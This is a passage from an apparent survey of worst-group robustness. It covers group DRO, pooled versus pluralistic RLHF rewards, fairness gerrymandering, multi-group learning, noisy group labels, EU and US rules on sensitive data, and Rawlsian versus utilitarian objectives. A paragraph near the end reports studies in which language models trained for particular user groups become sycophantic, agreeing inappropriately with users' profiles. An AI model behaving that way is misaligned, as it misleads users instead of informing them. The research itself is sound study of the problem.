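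Here the researchers used group DRO to choose the data and discarded the model it trained. At a billion parameters, that model did worse on all 22 sources than a normally trained model of the same size. The data weights it produced also favoured a different source of web text, so the best mix may not be unique.

Later comparisons are less favourable to DoReMi. *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) tested two sets of DoReMi weights on another model. One lowered perplexity by 2.6% compared with the Pile's default mix, while the other performed about the same, so the weights did not transfer reliably. *Aioli* (2024) reports that no existing method for mixing data consistently beat stratified sampling, and that some had a perplexity up to 6.9 points higher. Researchers still use DoReMi as a baseline, for example in *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025).

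### When the estimate is poor for the minority

Excess loss is reliable only when the reference loss is a good estimate of the loss achievable on each group. A group's reference loss can be high because its data are noisy or because the reference model learned the group badly, and subtracting the reference loss does not distinguish between these cases. Bad learning is especially likely for a small group because the reference model has few examples to train on.

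Suppose the lowest achievable loss is 1.0 for both groups, but the reference model has a loss of 1.1 for the majority and 2.5 for the minority.

| Group | Current loss | Reference loss | Measured excess | True excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Minority | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

Training would shift weight towards the majority, although the minority has four times as much to gain. A bad estimate can thus make a gap that developers could close look like one they can't. The bigram estimates avoid this only if they are about equally wrong for every topic, and that assumption is most likely to fail for a group with few examples.

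DoReMi has the same weakness, because its reference model learns from the default mix and may do badly on a source that the mix underrepresents. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference can change the weights, and on a second collection they got better results by retraining the reference on the new mix. They suggest that DRO could help minority groups but did not test this on groups of people.

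Raw losses can mislead in the opposite direction. *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* (2024) warns that a few outliers or wrong labels can raise a group's loss and keep the model from fitting the other groups. Bartelds and colleagues considered subtracting an estimate of each language's difficulty from its loss, but they knew of no reliable estimate for speech, so they limited the weights instead.

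A developer can test a reference model by training it on more examples from the minority group. If its loss for that group keeps falling, as some losses did in the learning-curve experiments on incomes and hospital records, the loss has not yet reached the lowest achievable level.

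## Language models trained on people's preferences: minority views in a pooled reward

A speech recogniser has one correct transcript to match, but people may want different answers from a chatbot to a question about grief or politics without any of them being mistaken. Developers usually still combine everyone's judgements by training on average loss, so the chatbot may not give the answer a minority wants.

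### How pairwise choices become a reward

Many chatbots learn what people want through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. If answer A scores d higher than answer B, the predicted probability that a rater will prefer A is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. The loss on each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's choice, and training minimises the average loss over all comparisons. The developer then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

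Suppose 90% of raters prefer A and 10% prefer B, and the reward model cannot tell them apart.

| Objective | Predicted chance of preferring A | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 |
| Worst group | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The pooled prediction is accurate, since 90% of raters prefer A. The greater harm to the minority comes in the next stage. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best language model multiplies its starting odds of writing A rather than B by e^(d/β), which here equals 9^(1/β). With even starting odds, it writes A 90% of the time when β = 1 and 99% of the time when β = 0.5. When β = 0.1, it almost never writes B, and even if only 60% of raters preferred A, it would write A 98% of the time.

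The worst-group reward gives A and B equal scores, so training doesn't change the language model's odds of writing A rather than B. A model that nearly always wrote A before training will still nearly always write A.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, showed that a reward fitted to everyone's pooled ratings averages the groups' preferences, weighted by their shares of the ratings. They also derived a lower bound on how far the resulting language model falls short of one trained for a single group. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive. Other things being equal, it is proportional to one minus the group's share, so it is 1.8 times as high for a 10% group as for a 50% group.

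Pooling also loses information about how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A by 2 points of reward and 40% prefer B by 5 points. The first group picks A 88% of the time and the second picks B 99% of the time, so 53% of all choices favour A. Yet B has the higher average reward, because 0.4 × 5 is more than 0.6 × 2. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that enough comparisons would reveal one person's rewards, up to a constant, but that recovering rewards is harder with a mixture of people. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) found that a single language model does best by following the average reward across types of user, and that this requires extra information about the raters.

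### Raising the lowest group's reward

MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, learns a separate reward for each group without group labels.

1. It assigns each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts that rater's choices.
2. It refits each reward model on its own raters, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle.
3. At each step of training the language model, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the model to raise that reward.

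The developer has to choose the number of groups, and each rater has to make enough choices to reveal a pattern. *MPO* (2025) criticises MaxMin-RLHF for the compute needed for several reward models and for unstable training. The early form of group DRO was also unstable to train.

Comparing rewards across groups raises the same difficulty as comparing losses across languages. A reward model learns only differences between scores. Adding a constant to all of one group's scores therefore fits that group's choices equally well, but it can change which group has the lowest reward. The developer needs a common zero point, such as the score of the starting model's answers.

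Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on film reviews written by GPT-2, a small language model. Of the simulated raters, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on the pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences are compatible, so a single review could satisfy both groups.

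In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated raters with contrasting preferences. The table shows how often a single pooled reward model correctly predicted each group's choices as the mix of raters changed.

| Ratio of raters | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 10:1, the pooled model's accuracy for the minority was below the 50% expected from guessing, so it tended to predict the opposite of what the minority wanted. A developer who counted every rater equally would not notice, because accuracy weighted by group size is 69% at both 10:1 and 1:1.

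The researchers then trained a language model, Tulu2-7B, for three pairs of opposing groups. GPT-4 judged how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's by each group's standards. Each cell gives the first group's result, then the second's.

| Pair of groups | Pooled reward, 1:1 | Pooled reward, 10:1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% | 57.5% / 60.0% |
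| Second pair | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% |
| Third pair | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

MaxMin-RLHF beat the 10:1 pooled model by 10 to 15 points for the second group. But its own training raters appear to have been evenly split, so the 1:1 pooled model is the fairer comparison. Against that model, the gains for the second group were 8, 2 and 3 points. With only 50 test prompts, each prompt counts for 2 points, so the smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

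A very small minority also provides little data for training its own reward model. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF's minority score on film reviews fell by 12.3% as the minority's share dropped from 20% to 1%. The score fell by only 5.5% with a method that lets the groups' reward models share what they have in common.

### A worst-group loss without a reward model

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on raters' choices without a separate reward model. The DPO loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the chosen answer, and less likely to write the rejected one, than it was at the start of training. The paper's method minimises the highest loss of any group, using much the same weight updates as group DRO. Its abbreviation, GRPO,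 more often stands for group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated algorithm.

In simulations where the groups differed only in size, fixed weights that corrected for size performed nearly as well as the new method. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, the fixed weights had no effect, but the new method still lowered the highest loss.

The researchers then trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They treated each country's most common answer as preferred and a random alternative as rejected. They used a close relative of DPO, and over five runs its robust version had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than the ordinary version. The worst-served countries were the second and fifth groups, which were Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the order above. Japan had the most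 questions of any country.

Each prompt in this experiment named the country, so the model could give different answers for different countries. The countries still competed for the capacity of a small model, as the languages did in speech recognition. The experiment also used only each country's most common answer, which removed any minority views within a country. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the worst group may lower average performance, and that their method offers little when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn.

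### When the groups want opposite things

In most of the earlier cases, a group did badly because the model had not learned the correct answers for it, and more of the group's images or recordings could help. If two groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, more ratings from the minority only give its preference more weight in the pooled reward. The toy problem had a similar conflict, but there a number in the middle was partly right for everyone.

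Text may have no such middle ground. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, others want a secular one, and a vague reply may comfort neither group.

The table shows what happens in the 90:10 example if the system can write only A or B.

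| How the system answers | Majority gets its choice | Minority gets its choice | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| A 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| A half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| According to the user's own preference | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes answering in proportion to the groups' shares, as in the second row, and infers the possible shares from the comparisons themselves. The worst-group rule selects the third row, where every user has an even chance of getting the answer they prefer.

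The model could also give a compromise answer. If people value their preferred answer at 1, the compromise at 0.8 and the other answer at 0, always giving the compromise raises the value to the minority from 0 to 0.8 and lowers the average only from 0.9 to 0.8. If they value the compromise at only 0.3, a developer who must choose one fixed answer under the worst-group rule will still choose it, and both groups will be worse off than with the coin flip. Worst-group training is therefore attractive when a good shared answer exists and average-loss training has not found it, as with the short, positive film reviews.

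### What real raters add

The two proposals relied on simulated raters or on survey totals. Much of the later work uses PRISM, a public collection of ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries. *PEBS* (2026) reports that a pooled reward model with 7 billion parameters predicted 64% of the choices of people who were not in its training data, only about 3 percentage points more than a model with half a billion parameters. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that describing the group in the prompt was not enough to fix this.

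Some of the remaining error is noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person gave identical answers to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. These cases came from a targeted search, so they do not show how common such inconsistencies are, but a method that gives extra weight to every unusual rating would amplify them.

A more basic problem is that raters can choose only among the answers they see, so no weighting of the raters can recover a preference for an answer that never appears. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among answers to 20 everyday prompts, including answers written to express contrasting values. Preferences varied widely within every country, but nearly all the English answers from 21 language models leaned towards secular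 values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained one with traditional values.

Asking one model to write four answers with diverse values raised that share to 60%. Language models trained towards a given set of values beat their original versions about half the time when trained on the usual answers, no better than chance, and 70% to 90% of the time when trained on the diverse answers. An AI judge both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so this shows that the models could learn the values but doesn't show whether users were happier. The team then used the new approach to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people.

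How developers combine the ratings matters too. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on the majority's rating for each answer. In the 90:10 example, a majority vote would record A as everyone's choice, removing even the small influence the minority has on average loss.

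Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, drew a panel of 145 raters from PRISM to match the US adult population on seven traits, including age, religion and education. Language models trained only on this panel's ratings followed principles from a separate representative US panel better than models trained on the whole pool. Reweighting the whole pool helped less. Matching the population corrects for groups missing from the ratings, but a group that makes up 10% of the population still gets about 10% of the weight.

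### Answers that depend on the user

The approach in the last row of the 90:10 table avoids the conflict by giving different users different answers. Even if the system misjudges one user in ten in each group, both groups get their choice 90% of the time. Developers can describe the user in the prompt, as Ramesh and colleagues did, or train separate models. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) fits a reward model for each country, using only comparisons where that country's raters disagree with a global reward model.

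*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turned survey answers from 20 countries into about 500,000 artificial comparisons and trained separate models for five of them. The training brought the models' answers closer to each country's measured values, reducing the error by up to 27.7%. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the new models' answers more typical of their country. The question was about national values, so someone who disagrees with most of their compatriots might like the new answers less.

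Country and demographic group are only rough guides to what someone wants. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that a person's rating habits or moral values predict their safety judgements better than demographics do. In the study by Ali and colleagues, agreement on toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

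Adapting to groups can also widen the gaps between them. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four language models to each of 13 US groups, using equal amounts of training data for the groups they compared. With DPO, the models matched every group better, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups grew for all five traits that defined the groups. The increase was statistically clear for politics, gender and marital status. Democrats started ahead of Republicans and gained more, which roughly doubled the gap. Women started behind men but gained about three times as much and overtook them.

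Another objection is that a system can learn to agree with users instead of helping them, which is called sycophancy. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model for a group changed how sycophantic it was, even when the test questions gave no hint of who was asking, and that the changes differed between groups. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that placing a matching user profile just before a question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested. The problem may be avoidable, since *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found no such increase from user context in GPT 5.1. The 2025 paper suggests that a model can acknowledge a user's political views and still introduce others.

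*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) adds the risks that people will see mostly views they already hold and that models will use sensitive details where they don't belong. A detailed profile could also help a system manipulate its user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) replies that imposing the majority's preferences on everyone is also a form of manipulation, and that safeguards and user control can manage the risks. That reply is stronger for matters of taste or faith than for matters of fact, because if a user prefers a false answer, a model can have a low preference loss for that user and still be wrong.

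## Which groups to protect

Worst-group training lowers the highest loss among the groups a developer lists, but it guarantees nothing for groups missing from the list. Similarly, adapting a chatbot to a country's typical survey answers can fail people who disagree with most of their compatriots, because the developer recorded only their country.

Suppose a developer in the toy problem lists only groups inside the majority, such as its men and its women. Every listed group needs the answer −1, so minimising worst-group risk gives θ = −1. The minority's loss is then 4, compared with 3.24 under average-loss training, which counts the minority's examples.

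*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* gives a general version of this result. However a population is divided into groups, there is at least one group whose omission makes group DRO either pointless, because the average-loss model was already optimal for the remaining groups, or risky, because some group DRO solution has a higher loss on the omitted group than the average-loss model does. With two groups, a model that beats the average-loss model on the remaining group must do worse on the omitted one, because otherwise it would also have a lower average loss. The theorem does not show that omitting a group always harms it.

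### Fairness gerrymandering

A badly served group can go unnoticed even when the list of groups to protect covers everyone. Suppose Black men, Black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter of a population, and a model has these error rates:

| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| White people | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Everyone | 20% | 20% | 20% |

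Suppose a developer finds that a model's error rate is 20% for men, women, Black people and white people. If group DRO is given only these four overlapping groups, it has no disparity to correct. The groups' losses are equal, so their weights stay equal, and because everyone belongs to exactly two of the groups, equal weights amount to average-loss training.

The list of groups can also change which model has the lower worst-group error. Suppose another model has an error rate of 25% in all four cells, so its worst-group error is 25% whichever way the groups are defined. The model in the table does better than this when groups are defined by single attributes, with a worst-group error of 20%, but worse when they are defined by combinations, with 40%.

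Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this pattern after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one side. Their example is a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, and so accepts half of every group defined by a single attribute. They found similar fairness violations when they applied standard training methods to real data. In a milder case, the face audit found that Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women was about twice its rate for all women. Groups defined by a combination of traits are often called intersectional.

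### Too many combinations, too few people

Listing every combination of attributes as a separate group soon leaves too few people in each to measure its error rate reliably. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 people has only about ten in each, even if they are spread evenly. With ten people and a true error rate of 20%, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.2 × 0.8/10), or about 13 percentage points.

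Suppose the model's true error rate is 20% in every cell. By chance alone, about 110 cells would show no errors, and the worst cell would almost certainly show an error rate of 60% or more. Group DRO would shift weight towards the cells whose error rates were high by chance, even though the expected error rate for ten new people from the worst cell would still be 20%. Reducing the standard error of each cell's error rate to 2 percentage points would take 400 people per cell, or about 410,000 in total.

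Kearns and colleagues address this by giving small groups less weight. They multiply the gap between a group's rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population, and require the product to stay below a tolerance. Their rule applies to acceptance rates or false positive rates, but the same calculation works for overall error rates. In the table above, Black women make up 0.25 of the population and their error rate is 0.20 above average, so the product is 0.05. For one of the 1,024 small cells, the product would be less than 0.001 even if the model were wrong about everyone in it.

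These products are much easier to estimate than the error rates. Kearns and colleagues note that for d attributes, a sample proportional to d/ε² is enough to estimate such a product for all 2ᵈ groups to within ε. But the weighting gives small groups very little protection. With a tolerance of 0.01, no group below 1% of the population can break the rule, however the model treats its members. Kearns and colleagues accept this because nobody can reliably estimate the rates of arbitrarily small groups.

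### How the need for data grows

A developer who can choose which group to sample next needs much less data than one with a fixed dataset. Let k be the number of groups, ε the acceptable excess in worst-group error, and d the VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns a class of models can fit. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) shows that about (d + k)/ε² examples are enough if the developer can choose which group to sample as training proceeds. For data already collected, such as a hospital's old records, *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (2023) gives a lower bound proportional to dk/ε². For d = 100 and k = 1,000, d + k is 1,100 and dk is 100,000.

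The k in (d + k)/ε² comes from hard cases in which the groups' losses are almost equal. In *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization via a Novel Notion of Sparsity*, Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán (2025) studied problems where a few groups have clearly higher losses than the rest. They assume that, for every setting of the model's parameters, there is a set of at most β groups whose losses are all at least λ higher than any other group's. The groups in this set can change with the parameters.

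Their algorithm first draws a sample from every group to learn which ones have high losses. During training, it then draws examples only from the groups that currently seem to be in the high-loss set. For a model with n parameters and a convex loss, the data needed for K groups are roughly

Kn/λ² + (C + β)/ε²,

where C depends on the model and the loss. The usual worst-case figure is (C + K)/ε².

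Suppose there are 1,000 groups, at most ten are clearly worst, λ is 0.2 and ε is 0.01. Ignoring C, constants and logarithms, the usual figure is 10 million examples. With ten parameters, the new figure is 250,000 + 100,000 = 350,000. With 1,000 parameters, the first term alone is 25 million, so the saving disappears. Nguyen and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm whose bound does not grow with the number of parameters, for cases where ε is much smaller than λ. In their experiments, the condition on the worst groups held near the best model. There is no saving when all the groups nearly tie, and minimax training tends to produce ties.

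### Searching for the groups with high error

A developer can also search the data for groups to protect. The search must be limited to groups that a fairly simple rule can describe. Otherwise it could select exactly the people a classifier misclassified, and every imperfect classifier has a 100% error rate on that group. As Kearns and colleagues point out, treating those people as a group only fits the fairness rule to chance features of one sample. The developer should check any group the search finds using data from new people.

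Kearns and colleagues showed that this kind of search is equivalent to training a second model to predict the classifier's decisions from people's protected traits. If about half of the decisions are positive and the second model predicts them better than chance, then either the people for whom it predicts "yes" or everyone else form a group with an unusual acceptance rate. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can always find such groups, even when they are simple combinations of traits, but ordinary training methods often work in practice.

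The researchers used such searches to train classifiers on the Communities and Crime data. The classifiers had roughly equal false positive rates across every group that can be defined by applying a cutoff to a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes. This criterion only requires the rates to be equal, so a classifier that gives everyone the same answer also satisfies it.

### Every group that a simple rule can describe

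The goal of multi-group learning is one predictor that does nearly as well on every group in a large collection as the best model for that group. The collection might contain every group that a small decision tree can pick out from patients' records. Because the predictor is judged by its excess loss over each group's best model, a group with unpredictable outcomes does not dominate training as it can in group DRO.

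In this theory, a group's members can be identified from the inputs, so the best predictions for one group do not conflict with those for another. The only difficulty is learning those predictions from limited data. The theory does not cover the minority in the original toy problem, because its members cannot be identified from the inputs.

*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) describes an algorithm by Tosh and Hsu that builds the predictor as a list of rules. It starts with a simple predictor, searches for a group and a model that would predict better for that group, and adds a rule that applies that model to the group's members. It repeats the search until it finds no worthwhile improvement. The data it needs grow as 1/ε³. Okoroafor's own algorithm reduces this to 1/ε², which is 100 times less at ε = 0.01 if constants are ignored. Okoroafor's algorithm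 relies on a subroutine that searches over groups and models jointly, which can be hard even when searching over either one alone is easy.

Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,049 groups if a description can leave some attributes open, as "women over 60" does. Each person belongs to 1,024 of them. Okoroafor proves that, for such groups, the data needed grow only with the logarithm of that number, about 7. But guaranteeing a given excess loss within every group that makes up at least 1% of the population takes about 100 times as much data as guaranteeing it for the whole population. For more general collections of groups, Okoroafor's guarantee takes 10,000 times as much.

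*A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) shows that, even with only two candidate classifiers, the error guarantee must worsen with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from 20 groups to 1,000 raises that factor by about half.

Multicalibration is a different guarantee for the same kind of collection of groups. A predictor is multicalibrated if its probabilities are approximately right within every group, so that among women over 60 with a predicted 20% risk of illness, about 20% fall ill. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proved that such a predictor exists for any collection of large groups and only has to be slightly more complex than the rules that define the groups.

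Calibration does not guarantee a low loss. In the earlier hospital example, predicting a 30% risk for everyone in group B is perfectly calibrated but gives a loss of 0.21.

### Who decides and who is left out

The table compares the main ways to choose groups.

| Groups to protect | Who decides | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Legally protected traits | Legislators and courts | People with a disadvantage the law does not name, such as a regional accent |
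| Groups with a history of disadvantage | Whoever weighs the historical evidence | Groups whose disadvantage is new or undocumented |
| Groups found by searching for high error | Whoever chooses the data and the search method | Groups with unrecorded traits, or too few people to rule out chance |
| All groups above a minimum size | Whoever sets the minimum | Every smaller group |
| All groups a simple rule can describe | Whoever chooses the inputs and the permitted rules | Small groups, and groups that only a complex rule or an unrecorded trait would identify |

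A legal list has public authority behind it, but its exact wording determines who is protected. Kearns and colleagues cite a ProPublica report that Facebook's hate-speech policy in 2017 protected any combination of listed traits, such as race, sex and religious affiliation. Black women therefore counted as a protected group, but older women would not have, because age was not on the list.

History is a good guide to which groups to consider first, but it can be out of date. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation* gives the example of COVID-19, where the medically important groups changed with new variants, vaccination and earlier infections. A model that protected the groups known early in the pandemic could fail those that emerged later.

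A search can find groups nobody thought of, but it can also return groups with no obvious claim to special protection. In the census experiment described earlier, the model did worse on men, whose incomes were harder to predict. DRO without group labels has a similar problem because it protects every group above a chosen size.

Every technical approach still requires a person to choose which groups to protect. Protecting "every group a decision tree can describe", for example, requires choosing which traits the tree can use and how small a group can be. A reasonable compromise is to audit many groups but use a short list in training, adding a group to the list when new data confirm that the model performs badly on it.

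### When the group labels are wrong

People may hide their religion or sexual orientation in a survey, and a classifier that guesses race from photographs makes mistakes. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, calculated how much protection remains when group labels contain such errors.

Suppose a group has 100 members, but ten of them are not labelled as members and ten outsiders are. The model is wrong about 20 of the 100 people with the label. In the worst case, it is right about all ten outsiders and wrong about all ten unlabelled members, so it is wrong about 30 of the true members. A 20% limit on the labelled group's error therefore guarantees only 30% for the real group. Wang and colleagues proved that, in general, if label errors leave a group's size unchanged, its true error rate exceeds the limit by at most the share of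 its members with the wrong label.

Marking errors that change the group's size can do more damage. The mark described earlier is right nine times out of ten when the minority is 10% of the population, so half of the people marked as minority actually belong to the majority. If the marks are wrong at random, a model error rate of 20% among the people marked as minority could mean 40% for the actual minority and 0% for the majority.

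One remedy is to enforce the limit for every group that could plausibly be the true one, given the noisy labels. Wang and colleagues do this with DRO, using an uncertainty set around each labelled group whose size depends on the rate of label errors. This can make the model more cautious than necessary. Their second method uses a small extra dataset with both true and noisy labels to estimate how the two relate, then enforces the limit under every assignment of people to groups that fits those estimates. In two case studies, both methods met the requirements for the true groups on average, while training on the noisy labels alone did not.

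### When the list is incomplete

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation* also tests what happens when a developer knows only one relevant attribute. For chest X-rays, the researchers revealed patients' race or gender and then measured accuracy for every combination of the two. For toxic comments, they revealed one identity, such as "Muslim", and measured accuracy across all the identities in the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

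| Data and known attribute | Average loss | Balanced classes | Group DRO | The paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, race | 41.7% | 71.1% | 69.6% | 73.4% |
| X-rays, gender | 41.7% | 71.2% | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| Comments, Black | 48.0% | 62.8% | 66.7% | 66.1% |
| Comments, LGBTQ | 48.0% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 66.8% |
| Comments, Muslim | 48.0% | 61.5% | 63.3% | 65.2% |

The paper's method starts from a model trained on average loss and looks for patterns in the model's likely mistakes. It then learns a small correction that applies only to those patterns. All four methods used the known attribute to choose settings, but only group DRO also used it in training.

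Group DRO did far better than average-loss training even for groups that were not on its list. But the group labels may explain little of this gain. Retraining the classifier with equal weight on each diagnosis worked about as well on the X-rays, and it reached 74.6% when the researchers chose its settings without group labels. The baseline for comments also looks weak, since the paper reports 63.2% for average-loss training with settings chosen without group labels.

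An incomplete list of groups can also cause harm when a developer uses it only to choose settings. Researchers tested one DRO method, which uses no group labels in training, on records of patients with acute heart disease. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.9% when they chose its settings using all the groups, 88.7% when they used no groups, and 47.5% when they used age alone. The age-only result varied by about 11 points between runs, so unstable training may explain part of the drop.

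### Who may hold the labels

Most of these methods require data on who belongs to which group, at least for testing. European data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and health, but not sex or age.

The EU's AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, process these data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendments entered into force. The new Article 4a allows the processing only exceptionally, where it is strictly necessary, and sets six conditions:

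- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- the organisation limits re-use and applies up-to-date security and privacy measures;
- only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls;
- no other party receives or can access the data;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
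- its records explain why the processing was necessary.

Outside high-risk systems, this is optional, so a company can choose not to look for a gap. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, but the amendments postpone this duty to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The deletion rule is also awkward for products that change often, because a developer who deletes the labels after closing a gap may have to collect them again to check the next version.

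In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long barred lenders from asking most applicants about their race, religion, national origin or sex. For home loans, however, it has required lenders to ask about race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can look for discrimination. It also lets lenders ask for such information to test their own compliance. Even a lender that has these records could not use race as an input to a multi-group predictor if it cannot base decisions on race.

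The objection to collecting these data is that doing so can expose people to the discrimination it is meant to prevent. In a January 2026 opinion on the amendments, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that the processing remain strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the final text weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data.

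If nobody measures a gap in performance, it stays hidden and people are harmed. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) stresses that biased AI can do real harm to disabled people. Their health data fall within the special categories of personal data, and a developer without access to such data may be unable to check how well a product works for them. The European Parliament and Council likewise call detecting and correcting bias a substantial public interest.

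The conflict is smaller when a developer needs labels only to measure a gap. A sample of 400 volunteers from a group is enough to estimate a 20% error rate with a standard error of 2 percentage points. Rare combinations of traits are harder to sample. If one person in 1,000 belongs to a group, a developer sampling at random would have to ask about 400,000 people for sensitive details to find 400 members, unless an organisation that represents the group can help recruit them.

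## Whether the worst-served group should decide

A developer with a settled list of groups and reliable labels still has to choose an objective. In the toy problem with squared loss, moving from the average-loss answer of −0.8 to the worst-group answer of 0 lowers the highest group loss from 3.24 to 1 but raises the average loss from 0.36 to 1. Whether this is an improvement depends on how one person's gain should count against another's loss, and collecting more data would not resolve that.

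### Two ways to count people equally

Utilitarians judge an outcome by the total or average welfare of everyone affected. In *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, Rigobon (2023) treats average-loss training as the utilitarian objective, assuming that a person's loss measures how badly off the model leaves them. Minimising the highest loss follows maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case result. Proponents of this approach in machine learning trace it to Rawls's difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they most benefit the least advantaged.

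Rigobon objects to the common description of this as a choice between accuracy and fairness, because average loss weighs everyone's needs equally, which can also be fair. Average loss treats people equally by counting a unit of loss the same whoever bears it, while maximin gives everyone, including the person who does worst, an equal claim to terms they could accept.

If the toy problem has 100 people, moving from −0.8 to 0 lowers the loss of each of the ten minority members by 2.24, or 22.4 in total, and raises the loss of each of the 90 majority members by 0.96, or 86.4 in total. Someone who adds up these changes will reject the move, because the total increase in loss is almost four times the total decrease, but someone who compares people one at a time may accept it, because each minority member's loss falls by more than twice as much as any majority member's rises.

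### Behind the veil of ignorance

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their class, their talents or even their idea of a good life. He calls this situation the original position, and the lack of knowledge a "veil of ignorance". He argues that people who see themselves as equals would be unlikely to accept lower life prospects just because others would gain more in total. They would insist first on equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, and then on the difference principle.

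The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment before Rawls but drew the opposite conclusion. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) argues that people behind the veil should assume an equal chance of being each member of society and choose the highest expected utility, which means choosing the society with the highest average utility. In the toy problem, someone with a 10% chance of being in the minority expects a loss of 0.36 at −0.8 and 1 at 0, so they prefer −0.8.

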